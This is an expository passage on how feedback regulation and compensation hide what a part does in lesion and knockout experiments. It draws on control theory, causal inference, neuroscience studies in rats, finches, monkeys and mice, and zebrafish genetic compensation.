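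So the better a regulator is, the less each of its effectors seems to do. With a gain of 30 each instead of 3, removing one effector has a direct effect of 3.3 but a total effect of about 0.05. Losing a part that all the effectors share has a much larger effect. If the thermostat fails and every heater stays off, the deviation goes from 1 to 10. A lesion study of this house would find an enormous effect for the thermostat and hardly any for each of the three heaters, which could lead someone to conclude that the thermostat keeps the house warm, even though it produces no heat.

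When the disturbance is zero, removing an effector changes nothing because the effector was not doing anything, not because other parts compensated. Its direct effect is also zero, so holding the other parts steady would not reveal its contribution either.

Some regulators hide a loss completely. In an integrating controller, the output keeps changing for as long as any deviation remains, so it can settle only when the deviation is zero. Suppose the three effectors work this way and share a disturbance of 10 equally, at 3.33 units each. When one fails, the deviation jumps to 3.33, then returns to zero as the other two increase to 5 units each. *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (Blom and Mooij, 2021) calls this pattern, in which a lasting change causes only a temporary response, perfect adaptation. Anyone who measures the variable after it has settled will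 find no deficit, however important the failed part was, unless the remaining effectors have run out of capacity.

### How load exposes a part

Real effectors have limits. Suppose none of the three proportional effectors can push harder than 5 units.

| Disturbance | Deviation with all three | Deviation with one removed | Total effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 1.5 |
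| 10 | 1 | 1.43 | 0.43 | 3 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

At a disturbance of 15, the intact system still copes, with each effector at 4.5. After one effector is removed, the other two would each need to reach 6.43 to keep the deviation down to 2.14. They can't go above 5, so the deviation rises from 1.5 to 5, which reveals most of the missing effector's contribution. At a disturbance of 20, all of it is visible, but the intact system is failing too. The most useful disturbances for an experiment are between about 12 and 17, where only the damaged system fails.

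The classic biological case comes from Walter Cannon, the American physiologist who coined the word homeostasis for the body's self-regulation. In the late 1920s he and his colleagues operated on cats to remove the chains of sympathetic nerves that run alongside the spine. These nerves speed up the heart, narrow the blood vessels in the skin, raise the fur and help release sugar into the blood. The cats lived for many months in the laboratory and seemed much like other cats. But in the cold their fur lay flat and their skin vessels did not narrow, so they lost heat faster than normal animals. Excitement no longer raised their blood sugar, and they were poor at hard physical effort.

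A cat without sympathetic nerves survives partly because the laboratory supplies the steady conditions that the nerves would otherwise help to maintain. A calm, well-fed cat in a heated room is close to the top row of the table. Some other organs probably took over too, since the cat can still shiver, but the healthy months alone don't prove that they did.

In *Escape from homeostasis*, Nijhout, Best and Reed (2014) worked out the limits beyond which several of the body's regulators fail. They fitted a simple model to measurements of the brown opossum, whose body temperature stays near 34°C when the air is between about 12°C and 30°C. Outside that range, its body temperature rises and falls with the air temperature. Halving the strength of the model's heating mechanism narrowed the range. By their equation, an opossum with this damage would have a normal temperature in air at 20°C but would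 be nearly 3°C too cold in air at 15°C. In air at 32°C the damage would make no difference, because the animal isn't using its heating. So a load reveals damage to a part only if the part helps to resist that load.

The same pattern appears inside cells. MTHFR is an enzyme that processes folate, a B vitamin. In modelling that Nijhout and colleagues describe, the rate of one reaction needed for making DNA hardly depends on how active MTHFR is until folate runs short, and then it depends on it heavily. A geneticist who tested well-nourished cells could easily conclude that the enzyme had little to do with that reaction.

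Testing under load also reveals parts that regulate nothing. A cat with a weak heart would do badly at hard exercise too. A load test can show that a part makes a difference under a certain strain, but we need other evidence to tell whether the part belongs to the regulator.

### Causes that leave no correlation

Removing parts is slow and usually cannot be done in people, so researchers often begin by recording several variables and looking for those that vary together. Regulators also interfere with this method.

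Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated about the simplest controller possible. The regulated variable is the sum of a disturbance and the output of an integrating controller. The output changes at a rate of 100 times the deviation, so the controller settles in roughly a hundredth of a second. Kennaway varied the disturbance randomly on a time scale of about a second and recorded everything for 1,000 simulated seconds.

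| Pair of variables | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance and regulated variable | Yes | 0.043 |
| Regulated variable and output | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and output | No, only through the regulated variable | −0.999 |

In these simulations, correlations are close to zero wherever there is a direct link and almost perfect where there is none. Kennaway counts any correlation smaller than about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero.

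A good controller should produce this near-perfect correlation, because its output mirrors the disturbance and cancels it. The regulated variable is what remains after the cancellation, about a twenty-third the size of the disturbance. It does not correlate with the output because the output changes fastest when the deviation is largest, so the deviation follows the output's rate of change and not its level. Kennaway proves that a quantity that varies within limits has no correlation with its own rate of change, since it passes through any given level as often on the way up as on the way down. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help. Sampling fast enough to measure rates of change could reveal the link, but the link disappears when samples are more than a second apart.

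The proportional regulator in the arithmetic above is less extreme. Its deviation is always a tenth of the disturbance, so the two correlate perfectly if nothing else disturbs the variable, but something else usually does. When Kennaway added an unmeasured disturbance with a tenth of the total variance to the integrating controller, it swamped the small variations that the controller let through. The output plus the measured disturbance should have matched the regulated variable almost exactly, but the correlation was only 0.13.

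These patterns can lead a researcher to the wrong part. Kennaway gives the example of a candle burning next to a thermostat. The thermostat warms up, the furnace runs less, and the rest of the room gets colder. A person who knew about the furnace but not the thermostat would notice that the furnace runs less when the candle is burning, and might start looking for a part of the furnace that detects candles, which doesn't exist. The thermostat senses only its own temperature, so it responds to a candle the same way it would to heat from a crowd of people or a warm day.

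### The Faithfulness condition

Computer programs that infer causes from correlations usually assume the Faithfulness condition, which says that a cause always shows up as a statistical dependence. More exactly, if two variables are independent in the data, that must follow from the structure of the causal diagram and not from effects that happen to cancel out. Kennaway's controller violates this condition because the disturbance acts directly on the regulated variable, yet the two are independent in the data. (The "faithfulness" of a circuit in a neural network is unrelated and means how well the circuit reproduces the whole model's behaviour.)

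When the condition fails, a program may leave out real causes or draw arrows in the wrong direction. Blom and Mooij demonstrated the reversed arrows for systems with perfect adaptation. They suggest that this error may explain why the arrows such programs infer from a widely used set of protein measurements do not always match the pathways biologists have drawn.

The standard defence comes from Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, who helped found the field. Suppose exercise burns calories but also makes a person eat more. The two effects could cancel, leaving no correlation between exercise and net calories, but only if their strengths matched exactly. If the strengths could take any value in a continuous range, an exact match would have probability zero.

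Holly Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, replies that nature doesn't draw these strengths at random. She compares them to rational numbers. A number picked at random from the number line has no chance of being rational, yet people use rational numbers all the time because they don't choose them at random. In evolution, animals that failed to keep their internal state steady tended to die, so most survivors have mechanisms that balance well.

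Her example is sea slugs that live in estuaries, where the saltiness of the water changes with every tide. The slugs can seal themselves off from the water, and two kinds of ion pump in their muscle cells keep the balance of sodium and potassium steady. Over the range of saltiness the slugs normally encounter, a researcher therefore cannot infer the salt inside from the salt outside, even though one affects the other in several ways. Biologists already know that salt gets into cells, but someone who had only the measurements would wrongly conclude that the two are unrelated.

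Andersen argues that it makes no difference to an experimenter whether the balance in real animals is exact. If two effects differ by less than the measurement error, the data look the same as if they had cancelled exactly. Slow sampling has a similar result. A process that recovers in 50 milliseconds will seem never to have moved if the instrument takes a reading every 500 milliseconds.

In *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, Weinberger (2023) agrees that breaches are common in regulated systems but thinks most of the debate has misdescribed them. Exercise and appetite cancel only if their separate effects happen to match. Feedback needs no such match, because the regulator responds to whatever deviation occurs. Kennaway's controller would still bring the deviation to zero with a gain of 50 instead of 100, but more slowly. So the argument from improbability does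 not apply to regulators, whatever its merits for matched pairs of effects.

In another defense, Jiji Zhang and Spirtes showed in 2008 that some breaches leave traces in the data, so a program could at least detect that something was wrong. They put the thermostat in this group. But Weinberger points out that in their diagram the temperature has no influence on the thermostat, which makes it hard to see how the device could regulate anything. Kennaway, whose controllers do sense the variable they regulate, found that the data always fitted some causal diagram perfectly, but the diagram was always wrong. This suggests that a program could not reliably detect the problem.

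Weinberger's own defence depends on time scale. He uses the Watt governor, a spinning device that closes a steam engine's throttle when the engine runs too fast and opens it when it runs too slowly. A brief extra load slows the engine for a moment, and a model of those moments will show that speed depends on load. Over a longer period the brief load has no effect on speed, so a long-run model can correctly omit it. A breach occurs only when someone applies the short-run model to the long run. He even thinks such breaches are useful, since people could hardly make simple causal statements about engines or animals if every small disturbance had lasting effects.

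This is a good defence of causal modelling, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know what a part does. In the long run, a single heater may make no difference to the temperature of the house. But the person who removed it wanted to know what it contributed, and the long-run model doesn't include that. Choosing the right model also requires knowing how fast the system recovers, which researchers often don't know at the start of an investigation.

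A missing correlation does not prove that there is a regulator, either. *When Dependence Disappears*, a philosophical paper on causal discovery, gives a hypothetical example in which predators hold back the growth of their prey in one phase of an ecological cycle and have the opposite effect in the other. When the two phases are averaged, predator numbers and prey growth look unrelated. A researcher has to intervene to distinguish such cases from regulation.

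### Testing for a controlled variable

William Powers, who trained in physics and engineering, devised an experiment for this purpose, the test for the controlled variable. In the papers collected as *Living Control Systems* (1989), he argued that animals act to keep their own perceptions close to certain targets. Understanding an animal's behaviour therefore means finding out which variables it is controlling. The steps, as Kennaway describes them, are roughly these:

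1. Choose a variable that the system might regulate, and a disturbance that ought to move it by a known physical route.
2. Work out how far the variable would move if nothing opposed the disturbance.
3. Apply the disturbance, keeping it weak enough and slow enough for a regulator to handle.
4. Compare the result with the prediction. If the variable moved much less than it should have, suspect a regulator.
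5. Look for something else that changed in a way that opposed the disturbance. It may be the regulator's output.

Someone could open a window in the house on a freezing day, expect the room to cool by several degrees, and find that it cools by only half a degree while the gas meter runs faster.

The test is good evidence that a regulator exists, but much weaker evidence of where it is. The fifth step may identify an effector, though the sensor and the target are usually inside the system and harder to find. Kennaway notes that it is easy to show that mammals regulate their deep body temperature, and less easy to find what they sense it with.

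The variable in the experiment may also be only closely related to the one the system controls. A household thermostat regulates its own temperature, which is normally near that of the room. The candle heats the thermostat but not the room, yet the thermostat's temperature stays steady while the room's does not. Repeating the test with other disturbances that affect related variables differently narrows down what the sensor measures, and sometimes where it must be.

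False positives are also possible, because things can resist change without feedback. A nailed-down plank resists being pushed, and Gómez-Schiavon and El-Samad (2022) warn in *CoRa* that a saturated chemical process can look like almost perfect regulation because its output barely changes over a wide range of conditions. Kennaway's definition requires a control system to draw on a source of energy, which suggests cutting off that source as a further check. If turning off the gas lets the room cool by the predicted amount, the resistance came from the heating and not from thick walls.

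### Measuring the effort

When a regulator masks a loss in one variable, the loss has to show up in another. In the three-effector example, the deviation rose by only 0.43 while the output of each remaining effector rose by 1.29. With integrating effectors, the deviation ended up unchanged and the output of each remaining effector rose from 3.33 to 5. So the experimenter should record the output of every known effector as well as the regulated variable, before and after the removal and under the same disturbance. In the house example, that means reading the gas meter as well as the thermometer.

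If removing a part makes effort rise while the regulated variable stays constant, some regulator is at work and the part was reducing its load. But a part can reduce the load without belonging to the regulator. In a heated house, for example, removing the loft insulation also makes the heaters run harder. Recordings from before the removal can show whether the part belonged to the regulator, because a heater's output rises on colder days, whereas insulation does not respond to the cold. The method also depends on knowing all the effectors. If somebody lights a fire when one heater fails, the other heaters' output may not change, and measuring only the heaters would miss the compensation.

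### Opening the loop

Holding the other two effectors at 3 units gave a deviation of 4, which showed the full contribution of the missing one. Engineers call this opening the loop. To keep the regulator from responding, the experimenter either holds the effectors at their normal output or fixes the sensor's signal at its normal value, then repeats the removal or the disturbance.

Feedback can be interrupted in living animals, though it takes drastic surgery. Physiologists have isolated the carotid sinus, a stretch of artery in the neck where the body senses blood pressure, and controlled the pressure inside it. The reflex then responds to the pressure they set, whatever is happening in the rest of the circulation.

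Models make it much easier to work out what feedback hides, because the feedback can be switched off. Nijhout and colleagues simulated homocysteine, a substance that the liver makes from methionine, an amino acid in protein. When methionine intake rises from 20 to 100 micromoles per litre an hour, the homocysteine level hardly changes. With the regulating interactions switched off, it rises in a straight line. They also simulated dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. Some people have gene variants that greatly alter the enzyme that makes dopamine or the transporter that clears it away. In the model, these variants raised the dopamine level outside the cells by at most 59 per cent and lowered it by at most 37 per cent. Without the receptors that sense dopamine and adjust its production and release, the figures were 109 and 62 per cent.

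Opening the loop in the dopamine model increased variation, which shows that the regulation exists. It runs at least partly through those receptors, since that is where the modellers opened the loop. An experimenter who opens a loop at one link after another can work out which links belong to it. As with the SCN lesions, this doesn't distinguish a sensor from a pathway that carries its signal. The dopamine result also depends on the model's accuracy, since the model contains only the links that the modellers included.

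Kennaway also warns about forcing a regulated variable to a chosen value. The regulator counteracts a weak attempt as it would any other disturbance. An attempt strong enough to succeed overwhelms the regulator and may put it in a state it never normally enters, where its behaviour may reveal little about how it usually works.

### The control ratio

Gómez-Schiavon and El-Samad turned the comparison between open and closed loops into a number, the control ratio or CoRa. It compares a system with a twin that is identical except for the feedback. The calculation goes as follows:

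1. Describe the system with equations, and let the regulated variable Y settle.
2. Build the twin by removing Y's influence on the rest of the system. Put a constant signal in its place, set so that every variable in the twin settles at the same value as in the original.
3. Make the same small change to one parameter in both, such as the rate at which the cell produces Y.
4. Divide the change in the original by the change in the twin:

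- CoRa = Δlog(Y) / Δlog(Y without feedback)

A value of 0 means that the feedback cancels the change completely, and a value of 1 means that it does nothing. For the proportional regulator in this section, the ratio is 1/(1 + G), so it is 0.10 with all three effectors and 0.14 with two. (This holds while the effectors are below their limits.)

One of their examples is a circuit in which two kinds of molecule, W and U, bind together and inactivate each other. W makes the cell produce Y, and Y makes it produce U. When Y rises, there is more U to remove W, so production of Y falls. The ideal circuit has a CoRa of 0. Gómez-Schiavon and El-Samad then supposed that the bound pair could still stimulate production of Y until the cell broke it down. The feedback worked almost perfectly up to a certain rate of production. Above that rate, CoRa jumped from nearly 0 to 1 because the bound pair had saturated,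 like heaters running at full power. Someone who tested the circuit only below that rate would see no sign of this failure.

CoRa measures the overall effect of the feedback for one kind of disturbance in one state of the system. It doesn't show which part of the loop is responsible, because the twin lacks all of the feedback from Y at once. To learn what a single effector contributes, a researcher would have to calculate the ratio with and without that effector, as in the change from 0.10 to 0.14. The twin is also hard to build from real cells. Gómez-Schiavon and El-Samad suggest making many versions without feedback, each producing its molecules at a different fixed rate, and using one in which Y settles at the same level as in the original.

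Kong and Liu (2026), in *A fundamental trade-off among noise suppression, response sensitivity and speed*, make a similar comparison with a feedback-free version. In the simplest case, where a single variable regulates itself, they derive an equivalent formula. The same ratio determines how much the variable fluctuates at random, how strongly it responds to an outside signal, and how long it takes to settle. The response to a signal matters for experiments that stimulate a part, because a regulator counteracts the stimulation as it would any other disturbance. The settling time matters for every kind of perturbation. In such a system, a loop gain of 9 cuts both the lasting response and the settling time to a tenth of what they would be without feedback, so the experimenter has much less time to observe the response before the system settles.

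## Choosing when to disrupt and when to measure

Animals adjust to a loss at different speeds. Reflexes act within a second or so, neurons can change how easily they fire over a few hours, and relearning a task may take weeks. The same part can therefore look essential on the day of an operation and dispensable a week later, even if both measurements are accurate.

A late measurement can understate what a part does, because the rest of the system has had more time to compensate. Measuring earlier reduces this problem but can overstate the part's role, since a sudden loss can also disturb areas that would work perfectly well without the part once they had adapted.

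### What the rest of the system has time to do

Permanent removal gives the system the most time to adjust. Surgeons cut or suck out the tissue, burn it with an electric current, or inject a toxin that kills the neurons but spares the fibres passing between them. The animal often needs days to recover before it can be tested, and in that time the swelling goes down, the surviving neurons adjust, and the animal may practise whatever it finds difficult. Other areas can also deteriorate. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, removed the primary visual cortex (V1) on one side of the brain in mice. They later found far fewer neurons in the part of the thalamus on that side that relays signals from the eye. Any lasting trouble with vision might have come from this loss as well as from the missing cortex.

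Reversible inactivation lasts for minutes or hours. A common method is to inject muscimol, a drug that silences nearby neurons by activating their inhibitory receptors. The animal recovers when the drug wears off, so researchers can compare its behaviour on drug days with days when they injected only salt water. A few hours is too short for much regrowth, but an animal can complete hundreds of trials in that time and learn from them.

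Silencing within a trial is faster still. In optogenetics, researchers add a gene that makes chosen neurons respond to light, then switch them on or off for anything from a few milliseconds to a few seconds. If the silenced trials come at random among normal ones, the animal can't settle into a way of working without the part. Fast feedback still operates, though, and monkeys in one earlier experiment apparently compensated within a single trial when experimenters suppressed neurons in MT, the motion area. (An ordinary ablation in a language model is closest to this method.)

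### Four results and their rival explanations

Suppose a researcher tests an animal immediately after disrupting a part, and again after it has spent several weeks without the part. There are four possible results, and each has at least two explanations.

| Acute deficit? | Lasting deficit? | If the part contributes to the behaviour | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing else can replace it | The operation also damaged something else, or another area lost its input and never recovered |
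| Yes | No | The rest of the brain replaced it | The sudden loss disturbed another area, which later recovered |
| No | Yes | The acute disruption missed much of the part, or a substitute coped only for a short time | Damage spread slowly to other areas |
| No | No | Compensation was faster than the measurement, or the test was too easy | The behaviour really doesn't depend on it |

Most disputes concern the second row. The evidence for replacement is good in some cases. *Methods matter*, a primer on permanent and reversible interference techniques, describes two areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements, the frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain. A monkey that permanently loses one area has only brief trouble with these movements, but the trouble persists if it loses both.

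The rival explanation dates back to at least 1914, when the neurologist Constantin von Monakow introduced the term diaschisis for a loss of function in an undamaged area that had been receiving signals from the damaged one. He used it to explain why patients often improve after a stroke even though the dead tissue does not grow back.

As a simplified example, suppose a neuron fires when its input reaches 10 units. It receives 7 units from its neighbours, in a pattern that determines when it fires, and a steady 4 units from a distant area. When that area stops working, the neuron gets only 7 units and falls silent, even though the pattern still reaches it. Neurons that are less active than usual tend to become more excitable, a process called homeostatic regulation. If the neuron's threshold falls to 6 over the next day, it starts firing at the right times again. It can recover without anything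 replacing the distant area because that area's input carried no information about when to fire.

This is an off-target effect, even though the disruption itself stayed within the target. More precise surgery would not prevent it, because the disturbance travels along the brain's normal connections.

### Lever-pressing rats and singing finches

Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* describes an experiment in Bence Ölveczky's laboratory at Harvard. Injecting muscimol into the motor cortex of trained rats stopped them from performing a task. When Ölveczky accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex during an injection, he decided to destroy the area permanently and see whether the effect was the same.

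In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) reported that rats could perform a learned skill without the motor cortex, even though temporarily silencing part of it disrupted the skill. The rats earned water by pressing a lever twice, usually 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat had developed its own sequence of paw movements to get the timing right, and repeated it precisely. Temporarily silencing one side of the motor cortex with muscimol severely disrupted both the movements and the timing in all five rats tested. Yet the laboratory had already found that rats without a motor cortex could still perform the skill if they had learned it before the operation. One of the five rats later lost its motor cortex in surgery, and ten days afterward it pressed the lever as well as before.

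The drug had a larger effect than the lesions, even though it reached a much smaller volume of tissue than they removed. In five other rats, stimulating the motor cortex with pulses of light also disrupted the lever presses, although the same pulses produced no visible movement when the rats were resting.

The rats with lesions probably hadn't relearned the task. They had no practice between surgery and testing, because a rat can't practise a timed double press in a cage without the lever. Otchy and colleagues chose the task partly for this reason. The rats also returned to their own individual movements, which relearning from scratch would hardly have reproduced so exactly.

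Nobody had mapped the circuit that controls the lever presses, so the researchers turned to zebra finches to find out what the perturbation was disturbing. A male finch learns one courtship song and repeats it for life. A brain area called HVC generates the song's timing. HVC receives excitatory input from another area, Nif, which adult birds can lose without any lasting effect on their song.

The experiments on finches went as follows:

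1. A toxin destroyed Nif on both sides in five birds. They didn't sing at all on the first day. When they started again two days after surgery, their songs were much as before.
2. Muscimol silenced Nif in five birds, which usually sang within 20 minutes. Their songs were badly degraded and resembled the babbling of young birds, or of adults that have lost HVC. The same dose injected slightly above Nif, and closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC.
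3. An electric current destroyed Nif on one side in birds that already had recording electrodes in HVC. The operation removed more than 80 per cent of Nif in four of 11 birds, and the main analysis used those four.

The third experiment covered the hours just after the damage, which ordinary surgery conceals. HVC's activity between songs dropped sharply, then recovered with a time constant of about three and a half hours, the time it took to regain roughly two-thirds of the loss. The birds resumed singing after about an hour. Some of their early songs were unrecognizable, but by the second day the song was reliably back to normal. HVC's pattern of activity during singing also recovered, and by the third day it differed from the original by no more than the normal drift in such recordings. Across all 11 birds, the more of Nif the current had destroyed, the more HVC's activity changed.

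This is good evidence that losing Nif disrupts HVC and that the disruption fades, but weaker evidence about why it fades. HVC drives the song, so its activity would return to normal with the song even if some other area had taken over from Nif. Otchy and colleagues therefore simulated HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons triggers the next. Without input from Nif, activity travelled more slowly and often died out before the end. When the simulated neurons could adjust their own excitability, the chain recovered. Real birds also sang more slowly and broke off early after losing Nif, then improved over the following days. The researchers acknowledged that other mechanisms might also explain this pattern.

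A later experiment makes it less likely that another input substitutes for Nif. Trusel, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, destroyed Nif and HVC's two other main forebrain inputs, one after another in the same birds, and the song deteriorated only temporarily. HVC evidently did not need either of the other two inputs to replace Nif, although in these birds it still received input from the thalamus.

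### Monkeys that compensated within an hour

Recovery can also happen while part of the brain is still silenced and the animal is performing a task. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (*Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, 2022) studied the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), whose neurons become more active as a monkey gathers evidence for a decision. Two earlier studies had silenced LIP with muscimol and found little or no effect on decisions, which suggested that the activity might be incidental.

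Two of the four monkeys judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right. The other two judged which of two targets, one on each side, had appeared first. All four answered by looking left or right. The researchers mapped the relevant part of LIP in one hemisphere and silenced it, using muscimol in three monkeys and a drug-activated receptor in the fourth. They silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as the earlier studies and followed the results trial by trial.

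In the first 100 trials, every monkey chose the side opposite the silenced LIP less often than before. In sessions with a clear initial bias, the monkeys got only about 60 per cent of the decisions toward that side right, compared with 80 to 100 per cent toward the other. The bias shrank over a few hundred trials and had nearly gone by trial 500 in most sessions. It also weakened from one session to the next in the three monkeys given muscimol. In the fourth monkey, the researchers varied the dose between sessions, which may have hidden any such trend.

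A researcher who averaged over whole sessions would have measured a much smaller bias. If a bias falls steadily to zero over the first 500 trials of a 1,000-trial session, its average over the session is a quarter of its starting value.

Recordings showed that the neurons stayed silent throughout, so the drug had not worn off. At the end of the sessions, the researchers offered two of the monkeys treats on both sides at once, and the monkeys still strongly preferred the treat on the unaffected side. This neglect of one side persisted even though their decisions in the trained task had recovered.

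This makes diaschisis a less convincing explanation here than it was for the finches. If a disturbed area had returned to normal, we might expect the side preference to have faded too, unless it depends on a different area. The improvement between sessions is also hard to explain by homeostatic regulation. LIP worked normally on the days in between, so any such adjustment should have had time to reverse, whereas something the monkeys had learned would remain.

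How the monkeys compensated is less clear. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that other parts of the decision network took over, perhaps the rest of LIP, LIP in the other hemisphere or the frontal eye field, but they did not identify which. Alternatively, a monkey might have offset its bias by learning to favour the neglected side slightly, without any other area taking over LIP's work. The experiment still shows that the absence of a deficit late in a session is poor evidence that LIP plays no part in decisions.

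### Instructive and permissive roles

Otchy and colleagues borrowed a distinction from genetics to describe their result. A part is instructive for a behaviour if it supplies information or computation that the rest of the system needs and cannot get elsewhere. It is permissive if the behaviour depends on its activity in the short term but gets no essential information from it. Someone reading aloud at night needs a book, which is instructive because it contains the words, and a lamp, which is permissive. If the lamp goes out, the reader stops but may be able to continue by moonlight once their eyes adjust.

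The definition of instructive is too strict for a part that has a substitute, because the information is also available elsewhere. Quintana and colleagues use the word more loosely, for a part that normally supplies the information even if another could. To distinguish such a part from a permissive one, they designed an experiment that uses light to silence the same tissue either briefly or for a long time. They tried it on V1 in 13 mice trained to lick when they saw a faint striped patch.

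| Stage | If V1 is permissive | If V1 is the usual source of information |
|---|---|---|
| Silence V1 for about two seconds on a third of trials | Deficit | Deficit |
| Silence V1 throughout every session for six days | Recovery, as another area adapts to the lost input | Recovery, as the mouse learns to use another source |
| Return to silencing a third of trials | No deficit, since the other area no longer needs V1 | Deficit, if the mouse relies on V1 again |

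In the first stage, the mice needed much stronger contrast to see the patch when V1 was off. They recovered during the second stage, and by the sixth full day they performed about as well as they did with V1 working, though the preprint's text and figure caption conflict on how much they had improved by the first full day. The deficit returned in the third stage and was already detectable during the half-session in which the researchers switched back.

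In the second stage, the mice detected about as many patches at the start of a session as at the end of the one before. This suggests that no other area was adapting to V1's absence each day and then losing the adaptation overnight, since V1 worked normally between sessions. If one had been, the mice should have started each session badly and improved as it went on.

These results suggest that mice normally use V1 to detect faint patterns but can learn to manage without most of its output. In recordings from three mice, continuous light reduced V1 firing by only about 76 per cent, so some of the recovery might have come from learning to use the weak signal that remained. However, the mice with V1 lesions also recovered most of their ability over about a week, which suggests that the remaining signal does not explain all of the recovery.

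When a behaviour has distinct stages, the timing of a disruption can reveal a permissive role more directly. Earlier experimenters had electrically stimulated Uva, a small area in the finch's thalamus, and found that the song stopped between syllables. This suggested that input from Uva triggered HVC's move to the next syllable. Trusel and colleagues used light to activate only the Uva neurons that connect to HVC, which stopped the song on about 1 per cent of trials. When they activated the surrounding thalamus as well, the song stopped on 91 per cent, and the birds froze and blinked as if startled. The current in the earlier experiments had probably spread beyond Uva. When the researchers silenced Uva in the middle of a song phrase, the bird finished the phrase but was less likely to begin another. Uva's input therefore seems to help start the song without directing its sequence.

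A part's label applies only to a particular behaviour. Motor cortex seems to be permissive for a lever press that a rat has already learned, but rats need it to learn the press.

### Genes that cells can apparently do without

Geneticists had a similar problem, in which permanent changes seemed to do less harm than temporary ones. A cell copies a gene into messenger RNA (mRNA), then uses the mRNA as instructions for making a protein. A knockout disables the gene, while a knockdown leaves it intact but reduces how much protein the cell makes from it, usually temporarily. The standard tool for knockdowns in zebrafish is a morpholino, a short synthetic molecule that can attach to an mRNA and stop the cell from translating it into protein.

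In 2015 Andrea Rossi and colleagues compared the two methods on *egfl7*, a gene involved in building blood vessels. Knocking it down with a morpholino caused vessel defects, but most fish with a disabling mutation looked normal. Either the morpholino was toxic and the gene did little, or the mutants had compensated for the loss of the gene.

They distinguished toxicity from compensation by injecting the morpholino into the mutants. A toxic reagent should harm mutants and normal fish alike, whereas one that works only by blocking *egfl7* should do little to a fish that has already lost the gene. At a moderate dose the mutants were less sensitive than normal fish, which favours compensation. The mutants had also increased the activity of other genes for proteins in the material around cells, which the knockdown fish had not. *tmem33 is essential for VEGF-mediated endothelial calcium oscillations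 and angiogenesis* describes the same test on another zebrafish gene, at a dose chosen to avoid activating a common marker of toxicity. The mutants were again less sensitive, and their blood vessels grew longer than those of normal embryos given the same injection.

*Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox*, a 2024 review, attributes many mismatches between knockdowns and mutants to off-target or toxic effects, particularly of morpholinos, rather than to compensation. It also notes that compensation can be present in older fish and absent in younger ones with the same mutation. *Systematic genome editing of the genes on zebrafish Chromosome 1 by CRISPR/Cas9* reports that mutants lacking *dpy30* form blood cells without obvious problems, although a published knockdown had disrupted the process. Without further tests, either compensation in the mutants or side effects of the knockdown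 could explain the difference. El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, point out that biologists had described compensation for a knocked-out gene in yeast as early as 1969, but still knew little about how it worked.

Later research suggested that the trigger is the breakdown of faulty mRNA. Many disabling mutations put a stop signal too early in the mRNA, and cells break down these copies. The pieces seem to increase the activity of genes with similar sequences, which sometimes have similar functions. Geneticists call this transcriptional adaptation. Deleting the whole gene leaves no mRNA to break down, and fish with such deletions often have more severe defects than fish with a small mutation in the same gene.

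Xie, Jakutis and colleagues (2025), in *Induction of a transcriptional adaptation response by RNA destabilization events*, tested whether destroying a gene's mRNA was enough to make a related gene more active. They left the gene *Actg1* intact in mouse cells and cut its mRNA with the enzyme Cas13d. After 14 hours a related gene, *Actg2*, was more active, although the amount of *Actg1* protein had not changed noticeably. They also inserted a small piece of RNA that cuts itself, which lowered *Actg1* mRNA by 53 per cent in one cell line and 93 per cent in another. *Actg2* rose more in the second cell line. A version with a single changed letter, which could not cut itself, left *Actg1* mRNA at its normal level.

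A knockdown that cuts mRNA can trigger the same compensation as a mutation, so whether a disruption is temporary or permanent matters less here than whether it leaves broken mRNA behind. This response differs from feedback regulation because the cell reacts to the broken mRNA rather than to a shortage of the protein.

A rival theory is that a protein called Upf3a binds to the intact faulty mRNA, recognizes its early stop signal and activates the related genes. The mRNA that Xie and colleagues cut had no early stop signal, so the theory cannot fully explain what happened in their cells. It may still hold elsewhere, because another group found that one case in zebrafish required Upf3a but not Upf1, a protein that cells need to destroy faulty mRNA.

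It also remained unclear how debris outside the cell's nucleus could affect genes inside it. El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation*, disabled genes across the genome in mouse cells with an *Actg1* mutation to find those required for the response. They had also given the cells a working copy of *Actg1*, so a lack of its protein could not be causing the response. They identified ILF3, a protein that binds RNA and moves between the nucleus and the rest of the cell. Removing ILF3 reduced *Actg2* activity in the mutant cells but not in normal ones, and the faulty mRNA decayed as before. ILF3 therefore seems to act after the mRNA has broken down.

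In human cells, the same researchers compared mutating each of 84 genes with stopping that gene from producing mRNA. They found 754 pairs in which mutating one gene raised the activity of another by more than silencing the first gene did. Most of the genes with raised activity became less active when the researchers removed ILF3. They confirmed the effect individually for only a few pairs, so most of the 754 are still candidates.

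Removing ILF3 from a healthy-looking mutant might reveal what the mutated gene normally does. But ILF3 has other functions, and the human cells eventually grew poorly without it. Deleting the entire gene under study is usually a cleaner way to avoid the compensation.

### Finding out what recovered

When an acute deficit disappears, the most direct way to look for diaschisis is to record from downstream areas during the recovery. Activity there should be abnormal at first and return to normal with the behaviour, as it did in HVC. Recording early enough is difficult because anaesthesia and surgery usually take up the first hours. In *Neuroelectrophysiology-compatible electrolytic lesioning*, Bray, Clarke and colleagues (2024) made 14 small lesions in two awake monkeys by passing a current through electrodes already recording from the cortex. Each lesion took less than a minute of current,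 and they could resume recording within minutes. Those electrodes record from the tissue around the lesion, so detecting diaschisis further away would require additional electrodes there.

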